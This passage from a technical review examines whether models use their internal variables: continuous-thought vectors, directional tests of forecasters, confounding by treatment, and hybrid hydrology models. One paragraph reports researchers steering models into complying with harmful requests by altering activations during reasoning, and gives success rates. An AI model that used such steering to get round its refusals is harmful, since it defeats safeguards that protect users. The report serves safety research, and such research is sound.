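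Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and replaces it with vectors one step at a time. It scores only the remaining words, so nothing directly specifies what the vectors should contain. CODI, a related method, trains a model to compress written reasoning into vectors by learning from its own written version. Coconut's developers proposed that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, because the model never has to choose one word. Researchers have described CODI's vectors as a scratchpad for intermediate results.

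The first evidence for these ideas was accuracy. In the original experiments, GPT-2 scored 97.0 percent with Coconut and 77.5 percent with written reasoning on ProsQA, which consists of puzzles about following links through a graph. On GSM8K, which consists of arithmetic word problems, Coconut did worse, scoring 34.1 percent against 42.9 percent. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) closely reproduced these results.

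### The same model on two tasks

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2 with both methods and added a control. The control uses the same training schedule as Coconut but replaces the fed-back hidden states with learned placeholder tokens. They then removed the vectors or placeholders from each trained model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

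| Model | Graph puzzles | After removal | Arithmetic | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 79.0 | – | 41.9 | – |
| Placeholder control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

On the graph puzzles, the control gets most of Coconut's advantage over written reasoning without feeding anything back, so the advantage comes mainly from the training schedule. Removing the vectors makes no difference on these puzzles. In arithmetic, removing them lowers Coconut's score by 28 points and CODI's by 16.

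Part of the arithmetic loss could arise because a fully trained Coconut model is not used to answering without vectors, but the control lost only 5 points when Aswal and colleagues removed its placeholders. They also ran each model on one problem and patched in activations from another. In arithmetic, patching all the vectors together restored the other problem's output better than patching any other part of the input. On the graph puzzles, patching the vectors restored nothing. These results are good evidence that Coconut and CODI use their vectors for arithmetic.

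Removing the vectors from one variant of Coconut raised its accuracy at arithmetic from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. Its training mixed the stages, so it had probably still practiced writing out its steps and went back to doing so.

Patterns in the vectors did not distinguish the two tasks. Earlier work had found that Coconut's vectors seem to search the graph, with more probability on the correct branches after each step. The placeholder control showed the same pattern. CODI's vectors, converted into words, often matched the intermediate results of a calculation. The control's placeholders matched these results more often overall, even though the control was much less accurate.

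Aswal and colleagues argue that use is a matter of degree. On the graph puzzles, they amplified by up to 100 times the vector directions that the loss was most sensitive to. At high amplification, this changed more of Coconut's answers than amplifying random directions did. This shows that the vectors can affect the answer, but vectors that large do not occur in normal operation, so it does not show that they usually affect it.

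### Visual reasoning

Some models that answer questions about images also reason in vectors. During training, a helper image, usually a crop of the relevant part of the picture, supplies vectors for the model to imitate. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested four such models by replacing their reasoning vectors with uninformative ones. The table gives accuracy in percent on VisCoT, a set of questions with helper images. The LanteRn and Monet results are from versions without the final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs.

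| Vectors supplied | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 78 | 76 |
| From an unrelated image | 64 | 73 | 78 | 75 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 80 | 71 |
| Zeros | 59 | 76 | 79 | 41 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 79 | 78 |
| From the correct helper image | 63 | 77 | 79 | 77 |

Setting Monet's vectors to zero lowered its accuracy, but removing them did not, so the zeros themselves caused the drop. An experiment that only set the vectors to zero would have wrongly suggested that Monet depends on them. On two other benchmarks, every model had at least one replacement that kept accuracy within 2 points, which is enough to show that the model can reach that accuracy without the information in its vectors. The vectors could still provide small benefits that these benchmarks, with only 265 and 191 questions, were too small to detect.

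Even vectors from the correct helper image hardly improved the answers, so poor vectors can't be the whole explanation. Viveiros and colleagues suggest that a crop contains nothing the model can't get from the full picture. A version of LanteRn that they trained with placeholders instead of vectors supports this, since it was as accurate as LanteRn with ideal vectors (79 percent).

They then hid the relevant part of each picture during training, so that only the vectors contained it. The resulting model scored 75 percent with the correct vectors and 59 to 61 percent with uninformative ones. In a second experiment, the model had to rotate a Tetris-like shape, and the helper image showed the rotated shape. Accuracy was 86 percent with the correct vectors and 25 to 30 percent with uninformative ones; guessing would give 25 percent. The same architecture can therefore learn to use its vectors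 if they supply information it needs.

The model scored only 33 percent on the rotation task, though, when it used the vectors it generated itself. Those vectors were nearly identical from one question to the next, with an average similarity of 0.98. The use condition holds but the content condition fails, because the model relies on vectors it cannot produce correctly.

### Steering and shortcuts

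Zhang and colleagues compared Coconut's vectors with written reasoning in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They swapped the reasoning between questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Swapping written reasoning cut accuracy by 19 to 50 points, while swapping vectors never cut it by more than 3.4 points. Swapping vectors still changed 8 to 23 percent of answers, so the vectors had some effect.

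They also tried to steer the models into complying with harmful requests by altering activations during the reasoning. This worked in 12 to 58 percent of cases when the models reasoned in writing and in at most 10 percent when they reasoned in vectors.

These models had learned to reason in vectors on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, so their vectors may have held nothing useful for answering general-knowledge questions or harmful requests. A written chain of thought is also usually much longer than the five vectors, so altering it changes more of the model's input. The results are therefore weak evidence about tasks on which a model has learned to use vectors.

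A second set of experiments tested whether Coconut learns shortcuts. When 75 percent of the correct answers in the training data were option C, about 70 percent of the trained model's mistakes were C, compared with 30 percent after balanced training. In another test, each training question came with a passage that hinted at the right answer. After this training, accuracy was close to 100 percent with such hints, 13 percent without them, and almost zero when the hints favored a wrong answer.

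But any model might learn to rely on hints this strong. Showing that the vectors encourage shortcuts would require a comparison with a model trained on the same data with written reasoning throughout. The closest comparison is between the first epoch, which used only written reasoning, and later ones. The share of errors that followed a misleading hint rose from 20 percent to nearly 100 percent when vectors were introduced, but the model had also had more training by then.

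### What training put in the weights

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, asked whether a gain from training lies in the vectors that replace part of a model's written reasoning or in the model's weights. A 14-billion-parameter language model learned to analyse chess positions in five written sections and then choose a move. Further training replaced the first two sections with four vectors, and reinforcement learning then rewarded good legal moves. During reinforcement learning, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 percent, but the model found the best move no more often than before.

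Kshirsagar tested the model on 100 positions before and after reinforcement learning, replacing or removing the vectors in five ways, and repeated the later test on 1,000 positions. Output counts as readable if it contains a move in the required format. All figures are percentages. The unaltered model scores 58 here instead of 61 because of small differences between runs.

| Vectors supplied | Legal, before | Legal, after | Legal, after (1,000 positions) | Readable (1,000 positions) |
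|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48 | 58 | 56.7 | 100 |
| One fixed average | 48 | 58 | 56.5 | 100 |
| Random noise of similar size | 48 | 60 | 55.5 | 100 |
| None | 44 | 57 | 54.7 | 100 |
| Padding tokens | 39 | 53 | 46.1 | 83.3 |
| Zeros | 1 | 9 | 11.3 | 19.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves from 48 to 58 percent even when the same average vector was used on every board. A constant vector contains no information about the board, so the gain must come from changes to the weights. The model's own vectors were almost constant too, with an average similarity of 0.992 between boards.

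Replacing the model's vectors with zeros sharply lowers performance, mainly because it stops the model from writing moves in the right format. Of the readable moves, 59 percent were legal (11.3 / 19.0), about the same as with the model's own vectors. The positions that produced readable moves may have been easier, but the drop in performance is still poor evidence that the vectors helped the model find legal moves.

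Kshirsagar also concludes that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disruption, because it kept 9 of 58 legal moves when zeros replaced the vectors, compared with 1 of 48 without this training. But the number of legal moves lost was almost the same, at 49 and 47. The suggestion that training with vectors improved the weights is plausible but uncertain. Reinforcement learning with fully written reasoning reached only 52 percent, which supports the suggestion, but each figure comes from a single training run and 100 positions. The model also wrote three of the five sections in words, so it could analyse the board there.

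### Evidence that the vectors matter

Chang, Bai and colleagues make the strongest case that the vectors are used as intended, in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026). They studied Coconut and CODI in models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and found that a linear map could recover much of the representation of each written step from the corresponding vectors. Small changes to an early vector, in a direction that favored a chosen answer, altered up to 24 percent of answers. Several such adjustments also improved accuracy on arithmetic and common-sense questions for every model and dataset, though only by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

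These results show that the vectors contain relevant information and can influence the answer. They are weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on them. In the same study, removing all the vectors changed only 10.7 percent of answers. Replacing them with another problem's vectors changed 2.5 percent, whereas replacing written reasoning changed 95 percent. Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret the vector replacement as transferring reasoning plans, because it moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3 percent of cases. If the alternative is a move away from that answer, 48.3 percent is no better than chance.

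Kshirsagar also describes contrary results from Switch, a model trained on mathematics that alternates between words and vectors. On problems that Switch had solved with the help of its vectors, setting them to zero reduced accuracy from 100 to 33.3 percent. Skipping the vectors lowered accuracy by 19 points, and replacing them with random vectors of the same size lowered it by 9.5. As in chess, zeros did by far the most damage. The two smaller losses suggest that Switch does use the vectors, but they probably overstate the effect across all problems, because the test included only problems that Switch had already solved. A disturbance could therefore make right answers wrong but had no wrong answers to correct.

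### A test with three possible answers

Removing or swapping vectors can show that information flows through them, but not what the model does with it. The vectors might carry an intermediate result or a finished answer that the model only has to output. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) introduces a protocol that distinguishes these cases and tests it on small language models whose modules exchange messages through a shared channel, called a workspace.

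In one example, the first module knows who holds each object and the second knows where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model has to combine the two. The protocol has four stages:

1. Switch the channel off, and check that questions needing both modules suffer while simpler ones do not.
2. Replace the first module's message with its message from another input, chosen so that each explanation predicts a different answer.
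3. Change only what the second module looks up in its own memory, to find out how the message takes effect.
4. Send one message to several modules, and check that each combines it with its own knowledge.

For the second stage, suppose that in the original input Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, a model that ignores the message outputs "room", one that passes on a finished answer outputs "kitchen", and one that looks up Bill in its own memory outputs "hospital".

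In the main models, the swap produced the "hospital" type of answer in 97 percent of cases (1,990 of 2,048), compared with 0.4 percent without it. Restoring the second module's original lookups undid the effect in all but one case. He and Wu also built small networks that each had to work in one of the two ways, and the test correctly identified which way every time.

The choice of ablation mattered less for questions that needed both modules than for simpler ones. In an earlier set of models, replacing the message with zeros, an average message or a message from another input always reduced correct answers on the harder questions, from 332–404 out of 512 to 108–140. On the simpler questions, zeros and averages changed the number of correct answers by at most 17, but messages from other inputs reduced it by up to 76, so a wrong message can lower accuracy even when the model doesn't need a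 message.

Setting the workspace to zero can also fail to show that a model uses it. He and Wu gave two models a second route between the modules and trained them to work without the workspace. Setting it to zero then reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Swapping the message still changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined result, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size.

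The same test would work on continuous-thought models. Suppose a store receives 3 crates of 12 eggs and sells 10 eggs, so 36 − 10 = 26 remain. In a second problem, the store receives 5 such crates and sells 20 eggs, so 60 − 20 = 40 remain. If an investigator replaces the first-step vector in the first problem with the one from the second, an answer of 26 means the model did not use the copied vector. An answer of 40 means the vector carried the finished answer, and 50 means the model got 60 from the vector and then subtracted 10.

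### Why some models use their vectors

The same methods produced vectors that GPT-2 needed for arithmetic but not for graph puzzles. Viveiros and colleagues cite a study by Dilgren and Wiegreffe that found a similar difference between mathematics and logic. One likely reason is that each step of a calculation depends on the previous result. The placeholder control, which cannot feed results back, nearly matched Coconut on graph puzzles but trailed it by 9 points on arithmetic.

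The training signal affects how a model uses its internal variables, even when the architecture stays the same. LanteRn learned to use its vectors once they supplied information that was missing from the image. He and Wu trained two identical models on different data, and one passed on finished answers while the other combined information. Both answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, so accuracy could not have distinguished them.

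Most of the models that didn't use their vectors could get the answer more easily from another source, such as the full picture, the original question or the remaining written reasoning. But a model with an easier source may still use the intended one. In some of He and Wu's models, the answering module had direct access to all the facts, yet switching off the workspace still lowered scores by 75 points.

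Retraining a model without an internal variable, as described earlier, is one way to check whether the model needs that variable to predict accurately. If the egg forecaster predicts just as well after shortages when retrained with r fixed at 0.5, training does little to make the network use r.

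## Testing whether the forecast responds in the right direction

A tester can check some of a model's responses without access to its activations by changing an input with a known effect and seeing which way the forecast moves. For example, raising the price in an egg store's demand model should lower the forecast. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), a paper on testing language-processing models, calls this a directional expectation test. The test compares two predictions with each other, so it works even for prices the store has never charged.

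### Mechanism consistency

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency*, turn this test into a score. They study models that forecast a system under a plan of future actions, such as drug doses or heating settings. A mechanism, in their terms, is an action, a quantity it affects, and a sign from domain knowledge. Price and egg demand form a mechanism with a negative sign. Mechanism consistency is the share of test cases in which shifting the action moves the forecast in the direction the sign predicts:

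mechanism consistency = windows where the forecast moves the right way / windows counted

Each window is a stretch of held-out history together with the plan that followed it. The tester shifts the action by quantile instead of by a fixed amount. If half of all held-out prices are at or below $3.40, a shift of 0.1 replaces $3.40 with the 60th-percentile price. The tester applies the shift at every step of the forecast, leaves the history and all other inputs unchanged, and averages the change in the forecast over those steps.

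A window doesn't count if the shift leaves the plan unchanged or the forecast hardly moves. The threshold for movement is 0.001 times the median absolute deviation of the outcomes, a measure of how much they typically vary. The table shows a shift of 0.1 applied to ten weeks of invented egg sales, with forecasts one week ahead.

| Week | Price | Shifted price | Forecast before and after | Result |
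|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.00 | $3.10 | 112 → 109 | Right |
| 2 | $3.10 | $3.20 | 108 → 106 | Right |
| 3 | $3.20 | $3.30 | 105 → 107 | Wrong |
| 4 | $3.30 | $3.40 | 104 → 101 | Right |
| 5 | $3.40 | $3.50 | 100 → 100 | Excluded: no movement |
| 6 | $3.50 | $3.60 | 98 → 102 | Wrong |
| 7 | $3.60 | $3.70 | 97 → 95 | Right |
| 8 | $3.70 | $3.80 | 95 → 96 | Wrong |
| 9 | $3.80 | $3.90 | 94 → 92 | Right |
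| 10 | $3.90 | $3.90 | 90 → 90 | Excluded: already the highest price |

The forecast moves in the right direction in five of the eight weeks that count, so mechanism consistency is 5/8, or 0.625. A model that picked directions at random would score about 0.5. Zhang and colleagues also shift each action downward, which should raise demand in this example, and average the two scores.

Excluding windows in which the forecast did not move can make a model look better than it is. A forecaster that responded to price in only one week out of ten would score 1 if those responses were all in the right direction. If it ignored price entirely, it would have no score, although it would clearly fail a test of use. The tester should therefore report the share of windows in which the forecast moved.

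A small quantile shift can also be a large change in real units. If the dose of a drug is zero in 95 percent of the records, a patient who isn't receiving it is already at the 0.95 quantile. Adding 0.1 goes past the maximum of 1, so the dose jumps from zero to the highest in the data.

### Accurate forecasts with the wrong response

Zhang and colleagues tested forecasters on eight public datasets with real actions. Four come from engineering (a greenhouse, a university building, district heating and a wastewater plant) and four from medicine (anesthesia, intensive care and two studies of blood glucose). They trained seven forecasting networks, called backbones, with five random seeds each, and varied three design choices:

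- Prediction space: whether the network forecasts the data directly or in the internal representation of an autoencoder or a similar network.
- Plan fusion: whether the plan enters with the other inputs or adjusts the forecast afterwards, for example through a gate.
- Plan encoding: whether the model's representation of each step in the plan depends on the steps before it.

The first two choices clearly improved accuracy. Forecasting in a frozen autoencoder's representation lowered the MAE by 9.9 percent on average, and adjusting the forecast through a gate lowered it by 12.7 percent compared with feeding in the plan at the start. No plan encoding changed the average MAE by more than 2.2 percent.

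Zhang and colleagues measured mechanism consistency using 21 mechanisms on five of the datasets. They left out the glucose studies, which record only one-off events, such as meals, that have no quantile to shift. They dropped the wastewater plant's single mechanism after seeing its scores of 0.03 to 0.21, arguing that the chemical acts too slowly to affect a 32-minute forecast. The next table shows the scores for the configuration they selected for accuracy, which uses the autoencoder and the gate, and the range of scores across all design choices.

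| Dataset | Example of a mechanism | Selected configuration | All design choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | Opening a vent lowers air temperature | 0.47 | 0.41–0.61 |
| Building | Raising the setpoint in heating mode warms the room | 0.49 | 0.44–0.53 |
| District heating | Opening a valve increases flow | 0.98 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Anesthesia | Propofol lowers blood pressure | 0.36 | 0.15–0.55 |
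| Intensive care | Norepinephrine raises blood pressure | 0.41 | 0.21–0.52 |

Averaged over the five datasets, the design choices scored between 0.46 and 0.59. The selected configuration was at or below chance on four of the five. One of the plan encodings had a slightly lower average error but scored only 0.56 on the greenhouse and 0.52 on intensive care. The small gain in accuracy therefore did not make the forecast respond reliably in the right direction.

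An average near 50 percent can combine very different results. In the greenhouse, the selected configuration responded correctly to the temperature of the heating pipe in 97 percent of windows, but to carbon dioxide dosing in only 8 percent. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so a score of 8 percent means the model has learned the opposite direction for dosing.

The scores also depended on the random seed. For one of the greenhouse's two vents, the scores typically had a range of 0.77 across five copies that differed only in their seed. The two vents open almost in step in the training data, so, as with McCormick's nearly identical inputs, it is hard to tell from the data how much each one contributes.

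The score also depends on the declared signs being correct, and one of them looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues state that raising the building's temperature setpoint in cooling mode lowers the indoor temperature. But an air conditioner with a higher setpoint normally runs less, which leaves the room warmer. Reversing this sign would raise the selected configuration's score on the building dataset from 0.49 to about 0.61. The configuration would then score at or below chance on three of the five datasets, which is still a poor result for the most accurate design.

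### Confounding by treatment

The medical datasets suggest why accurate models learn the wrong direction. Doctors give vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, when a patient's pressure is low, so high doses tend to occur with low pressure in the records even though the drugs work.

Suppose half of all patients would have a pressure of 50 without treatment, and the other half would have 80. Doctors give the first group 10 units of a drug that raises pressure by 1.5 per unit, which brings them to 65, and give the second group nothing. The most accurate forecast from the dose alone is 65 for 10 units and 80 for none. Raising the dose from 0 to 10 therefore lowers the forecast by 15, even though the drug would raise the pressure by 15. This is confounding by treatment, in which the patient's condition affects both the dose and the outcome.

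A forecaster that knows the patient's recent pressure can avoid some, but not all, of this error. In the intensive-care data, the model receives the doses that doctors gave over the next eight hours. A higher dose in the fifth hour is a sign that the pressure had fallen by then, which the model can't learn from the earlier history. This is less of a problem in district heating, because opening a valve increases flow, and the two also occur together in the data.

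Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, proves a general version of this. For a forecaster that predicts ordinary records as well as possible:

change in forecast = true effect of the action + confounding term

The confounding term disappears if the forecaster's inputs account for every common cause of the action and the outcome. Otherwise, predicting the records more accurately does not remove it.

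Bai also tested four general-purpose forecasters on simulated data where the action had no effect on the outcome but both had a common cause. The forecasters' responses to a one-unit change in the action were between 0.44 and 0.72, when the true response was zero. When the simulation set the action at random, which removes the confounding, the same forecasters correctly showed no effect.

### Forecast accuracy and causal accuracy

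Demand forecasts that use price have the same problem, because companies charge more when they expect high demand. Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, studied this with sales records from hundreds of thousands of trains. They raised the price by one step in two accurate models, LightGBM and a neural network called TFT. LightGBM predicted more demand in 13 percent of cases, and TFT did so in 28 percent.

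To correct for this, they train three models. The first predicts sales without using the price as an input, and the second predicts the price that the company will set. The third learns how the first model's prediction errors depend on the second's. This removes most of the price changes that merely reflect expected demand, provided the inputs cover the reasons for the company's pricing decisions.

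To judge the result, Crasson and colleagues needed an estimate of the true price effect. They fitted one line to each train's daily sales before a price change and another to its sales afterward, corrected for the day of the week, and measured the jump between the lines. The table gives four models' errors on sales and on these estimated effects. RMSE is the square root of the MSE.

| Model | Sales RMSE | Price-effect RMSE | Price-effect MAE |
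|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.687 | 0.216 | 0.139 |
| TFT | 0.704 | 0.191 | 0.126 |
| TFT with causal training | 0.722 | 0.122 | 0.127 |
| iTransformer with causal training | 0.750 | 0.120 | 0.126 |

The model with the most accurate sales forecasts made the least accurate predictions of price effects. Causal training lowered the price-effect RMSE by over a third compared with the ordinary TFT but barely changed the MAE. It apparently prevented a few very large errors without improving the typical prediction. The estimated effects are themselves noisy because each relies on a few days of sales. They would also be biased if demand shifted when the price changed.

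On hospital records, the advantage of causal training was too small to count as good evidence. The error in the estimated effect of treatment on blood pressure was 2.86 with it and 2.91 without it, and the standard deviations across training runs were about 0.1.

Bai reports a similar result on a separate set of simulations. Two general-purpose forecasters, Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, predicted the outcome more accurately than any other method that lacked access to the true model. But they predicted the direction of an action's effect correctly in 68 and 67 percent of cases, while a simple regression that did not correct for confounding was right in 77 percent.

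### Adding the right sign to the training loss

Zhang and colleagues found a way to make a forecaster respond in the declared direction, which they call directional supervision. During training, the model makes one forecast with the real plan and another with an action shifted upward. An extra loss term penalizes the part of the change that goes the wrong way:

directional loss = total wrong-way movement / total movement

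Over the ten weeks of egg sales, the forecast moved by 19 cartons in total, 7 of them in the wrong direction, so the directional loss is 7/19, or about 0.37. Training adds 0.1 times this loss to the ordinary forecasting loss.

The penalty was applied to 12 of the 21 mechanisms, and the other nine were kept for testing. The table shows an upward shift in mechanism consistency after the penalty was applied, based on some mechanisms from each group.

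| Mechanism | Penalized in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse vent and air temperature | Yes | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Oxygen supply and blood oxygen | Yes | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Norepinephrine and blood pressure | Yes | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Phenylephrine and blood pressure | No | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Vasopressin and blood pressure | No | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Carbon dioxide dosing and level | No | 0.10 | 0.15 |
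| Dopamine and heart rate | No | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Every penalized mechanism scored above 0.99 on held-out windows. The median change in MAE was −0.05 percent, so getting the sign right did not reduce accuracy. The models also passed when the tester shifted the action downward, which never happened in training. This adds little evidence, because a forecast that always rises when the dose goes up will also fall when the dose comes back down.

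The mechanisms without a penalty mostly failed to improve. Two scores stayed near 1, and four changed by less than 0.08 and remained well below chance. The other three moved further from their declared signs, although one of those signs, for the setpoint in cooling mode, was doubtful. Norepinephrine, phenylephrine and vasopressin all raise blood pressure, but the model learned the correct direction only for norepinephrine, the only one of the three with a penalty. A perfect score after this training may therefore reflect only the signs in the loss, not any wider knowledge of how the system works. Training would also enforce a declared sign that was wrong.

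Accuracy did not suffer, even though confounded associations help to predict the records. The model may be finding the same information in other inputs. Doctors also give vasopressin when pressure is low, so the model may have partly replaced norepinephrine with vasopressin as a warning sign. The fall in vasopressin's score fits this explanation, but Zhang and colleagues have no evidence about the cause. The result may not hold elsewhere, since Crasson and colleagues' causal models lost some accuracy.

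### Size, cause and unfamiliar values

Mechanism consistency treats a rise of 0.1 in blood pressure the same as a rise of 10, provided both pass the threshold. Directional supervision also ignores the size of the effect, because its loss depends only on the share of movement that goes the wrong way. A planner choosing a dose needs to know how large the effect is.

*Attenuated in-context identification in time-series foundation models* (Won, 2026) measured the size of Chronos-2's response to inputs in simulated machines, where the true effect of any input was known. The model responded in the right direction, but its response was only 0.33 to 0.80 of the correct size. Won also tested the model on real machines by replacing the future inputs with those from another period. The forecasts got worse, which showed that Chronos-2 used the inputs but did not show that its responses were too weak.

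Confounding can make a response too large instead. In one of Bai's simulations, where the true effect was 1, Chronos-2's response was 1.72 with confounded data and 0.75 with randomized data. Both responses would pass a test of direction. A response can also have the correct sign because of an association alone. Patients in shock often have a fast heartbeat and may receive dopamine, so a model could link dopamine to a higher heart rate without learning the drug's effect.

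The quantile shift also stays within the range of values in the data. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested changes beyond that range. It added effects of known size to series from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Each model received a history in which several inputs changed, then forecast the result of another change. When that change repeated one from the history, the models' errors were 48 to 85 percent lower than those of a forecast that repeats the last value. When it went beyond the values in the history, their errors ranged from 50 percent lower to 7 percent higher than those of the simple forecast.

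### Testing what a model learns next

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed a different test that also leaves the activations alone. Despite its name, their inductive-bias probe trains copies of the whole model on new tasks and examines how they generalise, in four steps:

1. Specify the state that the model should have learned to track, such as the position of every piece in a board game.
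2. Create many small datasets with invented labels that depend only on this state.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset.
4. Compare the copies' predictions for new inputs. Inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, and inputs with different states should often get different ones.

For the egg forecaster, the state could be "shortage" or "normal", with an invented label of 1 for shortages. After a few labelled examples from December, a model that organises weeks by regime should also label a June shortage 1, while one that organises them by date would be more likely to extend that label to well-stocked weeks in December.

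Vafa and colleagues applied the test to a transformer trained on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers defined the state as the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because Newton's laws determine each orbit from these. They then trained copies of the transformer to predict new quantities that depended only on this state. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

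They also trained the model to predict the force of gravity and searched for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas did not include distance. A comparison model with direct access to the state recovered Newton's law every time.

Othello gave a similar result. A transformer trained on the game's moves almost always produced legal ones. On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A network with the same architecture but no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained models tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves, which is enough to predict a legal move. Linear probes can still read the board from such networks, as described earlier, so a network can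 contain information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task.

The extra training in this test changes the model's weights, so a failure shows how the model adapts and not necessarily how it made its original forecasts. The orbit model also didn't need Newton's laws to be accurate, since each planet follows an ellipse and a model can continue the curve.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict orbits. They gave the networks exact coordinates instead of dividing space into thousands of bins, and added noise to the training data to stop errors from building up. Networks that received a long history fitted ellipses, while those that received only the most recent positions developed internal representations of force. The failure that Vafa and colleagues found is therefore not a general limit of transformers.

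### Which variable produced the response

Even a response of the right size and direction does not show which internal variable produced it. In Zhang and colleagues' gated design, the main network never receives the plan, so any response to an action must come from the part that adjusts the forecast afterwards. But that part has many internal variables, and the test does not distinguish between them.

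The egg forecasters from the start of the report show that a forecast can respond in the right direction even when the model doesn't use r as intended. Suppose a store sells 40 cartons in a week with no empty shelves, and we change the daily sales so that the same 40 cartons sell out by Wednesday. The forecast should rise from 40 to 100. The calendar version fails this test because the change doesn't affect its r. The version that ignores r and the version in which r pushes the forecast the wrong way both pass, because q raises their forecasts.

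The designer, with access to the activations, can distinguish these cases by changing the daily sales again while holding r at 0. If r works as intended, the forecast stays at 40. If the later layers ignore r, the forecast still rises to 100. If r moves the forecast in the wrong direction, the forecast rises to 120 because r no longer subtracts 20 cartons.

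## Variables that carry a physical or human name

In some models, designers name the internal variables in advance, using names such as "soil moisture", "snow" or "bone spurs". The name describes what the designer wants the variable to represent, but people can easily mistake the variable's value for a measurement. River-flow forecasting is a good field for testing such names, because hydrologists use some models whose variables all have physical names and also neural networks whose variables have none.

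### Models made of buckets

A river's catchment is the land that drains into it. A bucket model divides the water in a catchment among a few stores, such as snow, soil and groundwater. The simplest kind of store has a content S and a parameter k, in days:

- outflow = S / k
- new S = S + rain − evaporation − outflow

If the store holds 100 mm of water, spread over the catchment, and k is 20, 5 mm flows out that day. With 8 mm of rain and 1 mm of evaporation, the store holds 102 mm the next day. Hydrologists usually choose the parameters that best reproduce past river flow and then keep them fixed.

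In a hybrid model, a neural network sets the parameters each day. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024), in *To bucket or not to bucket?*, used an LSTM to set the eight parameters of the Simple Hydrological Model (SHM), which has five stores. Such hybrids aim to combine the accuracy of a network with stores that people can interpret. But because the parameters can change daily, the network can adjust them to produce the right flow even when the content of a store is wrong. For example, an outflow of 10 mm could come from a store of 100 mm with k = 10, or from a store of 50 mm with k = 5.

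### A deliberately wrong structure

To test how much the structure matters, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues built two more hybrids. One had a single bucket. The other, which they named "NonSense", sent rain first into the slowest store, which normally stands for groundwater, then into a faster one, and only then through the soil to the river. They scored the forecasts by Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

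NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between the flow and its average)

A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the average flow scores 0. The table shows medians over 669 British catchments. Its last column compares the hybrid's soil store (or its only store, if it has just one) with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a record of past conditions that a land-surface model reconstructs from weather data.

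| Structure | NSE, fixed parameters | NSE, daily parameters from the network | Correlation with soil moisture (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

A plain LSTM without stores scored 0.87. The NonSense hybrid was more accurate than the SHM with fixed parameters in 60 percent of catchments, so a developer who compared only these two by accuracy would often choose the model in which rain reaches the groundwater before the soil. Accuracy was somewhat informative, since the NonSense hybrid scored 0.04 less than the SHM hybrid. But the single bucket, which leaves out most of the processes, scored 0.02 more than the SHM hybrid. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect that the NonSense hybrid would have improved with wider parameter limits.

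The soil-moisture result does not strongly support the SHM hybrid, because the control with the wrong structure, the NonSense hybrid, does almost as well. The SHM hybrid's soil store has a correlation of 0.86 with soil-moisture data not used in training, and the NonSense hybrid's store has a correlation of 0.85. Rain and evaporation largely determine soil moisture, and every hybrid receives both as inputs. In the single bucket, once the outflow is right, the store's daily change depends only on rain and evaporation, whatever the store is called. A stricter comparison would first remove the seasonal cycle from both series, because any store that fills in winter and empties in summer will match British soil moisture fairly well.

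### How a network gets around a store

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, found that in one catchment the NonSense hybrid kept the capacity of its soil store almost equal to the store's content. Any water above the capacity spills out at once, so new water passed straight through. The hybrid's network also adjusted the parameter of the slowest store so that this store barely affected the timing of the flow. As a result, the three stores in a row behaved roughly like a single store with a short delay.

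Even with its plausible structure, the SHM hybrid in the same catchment didn't use its groundwater store and sent most of the water through its fastest store. Its predicted river flow looked much like that of the SHM with fixed parameters, so the change would not have been visible in a plot of the forecasts.

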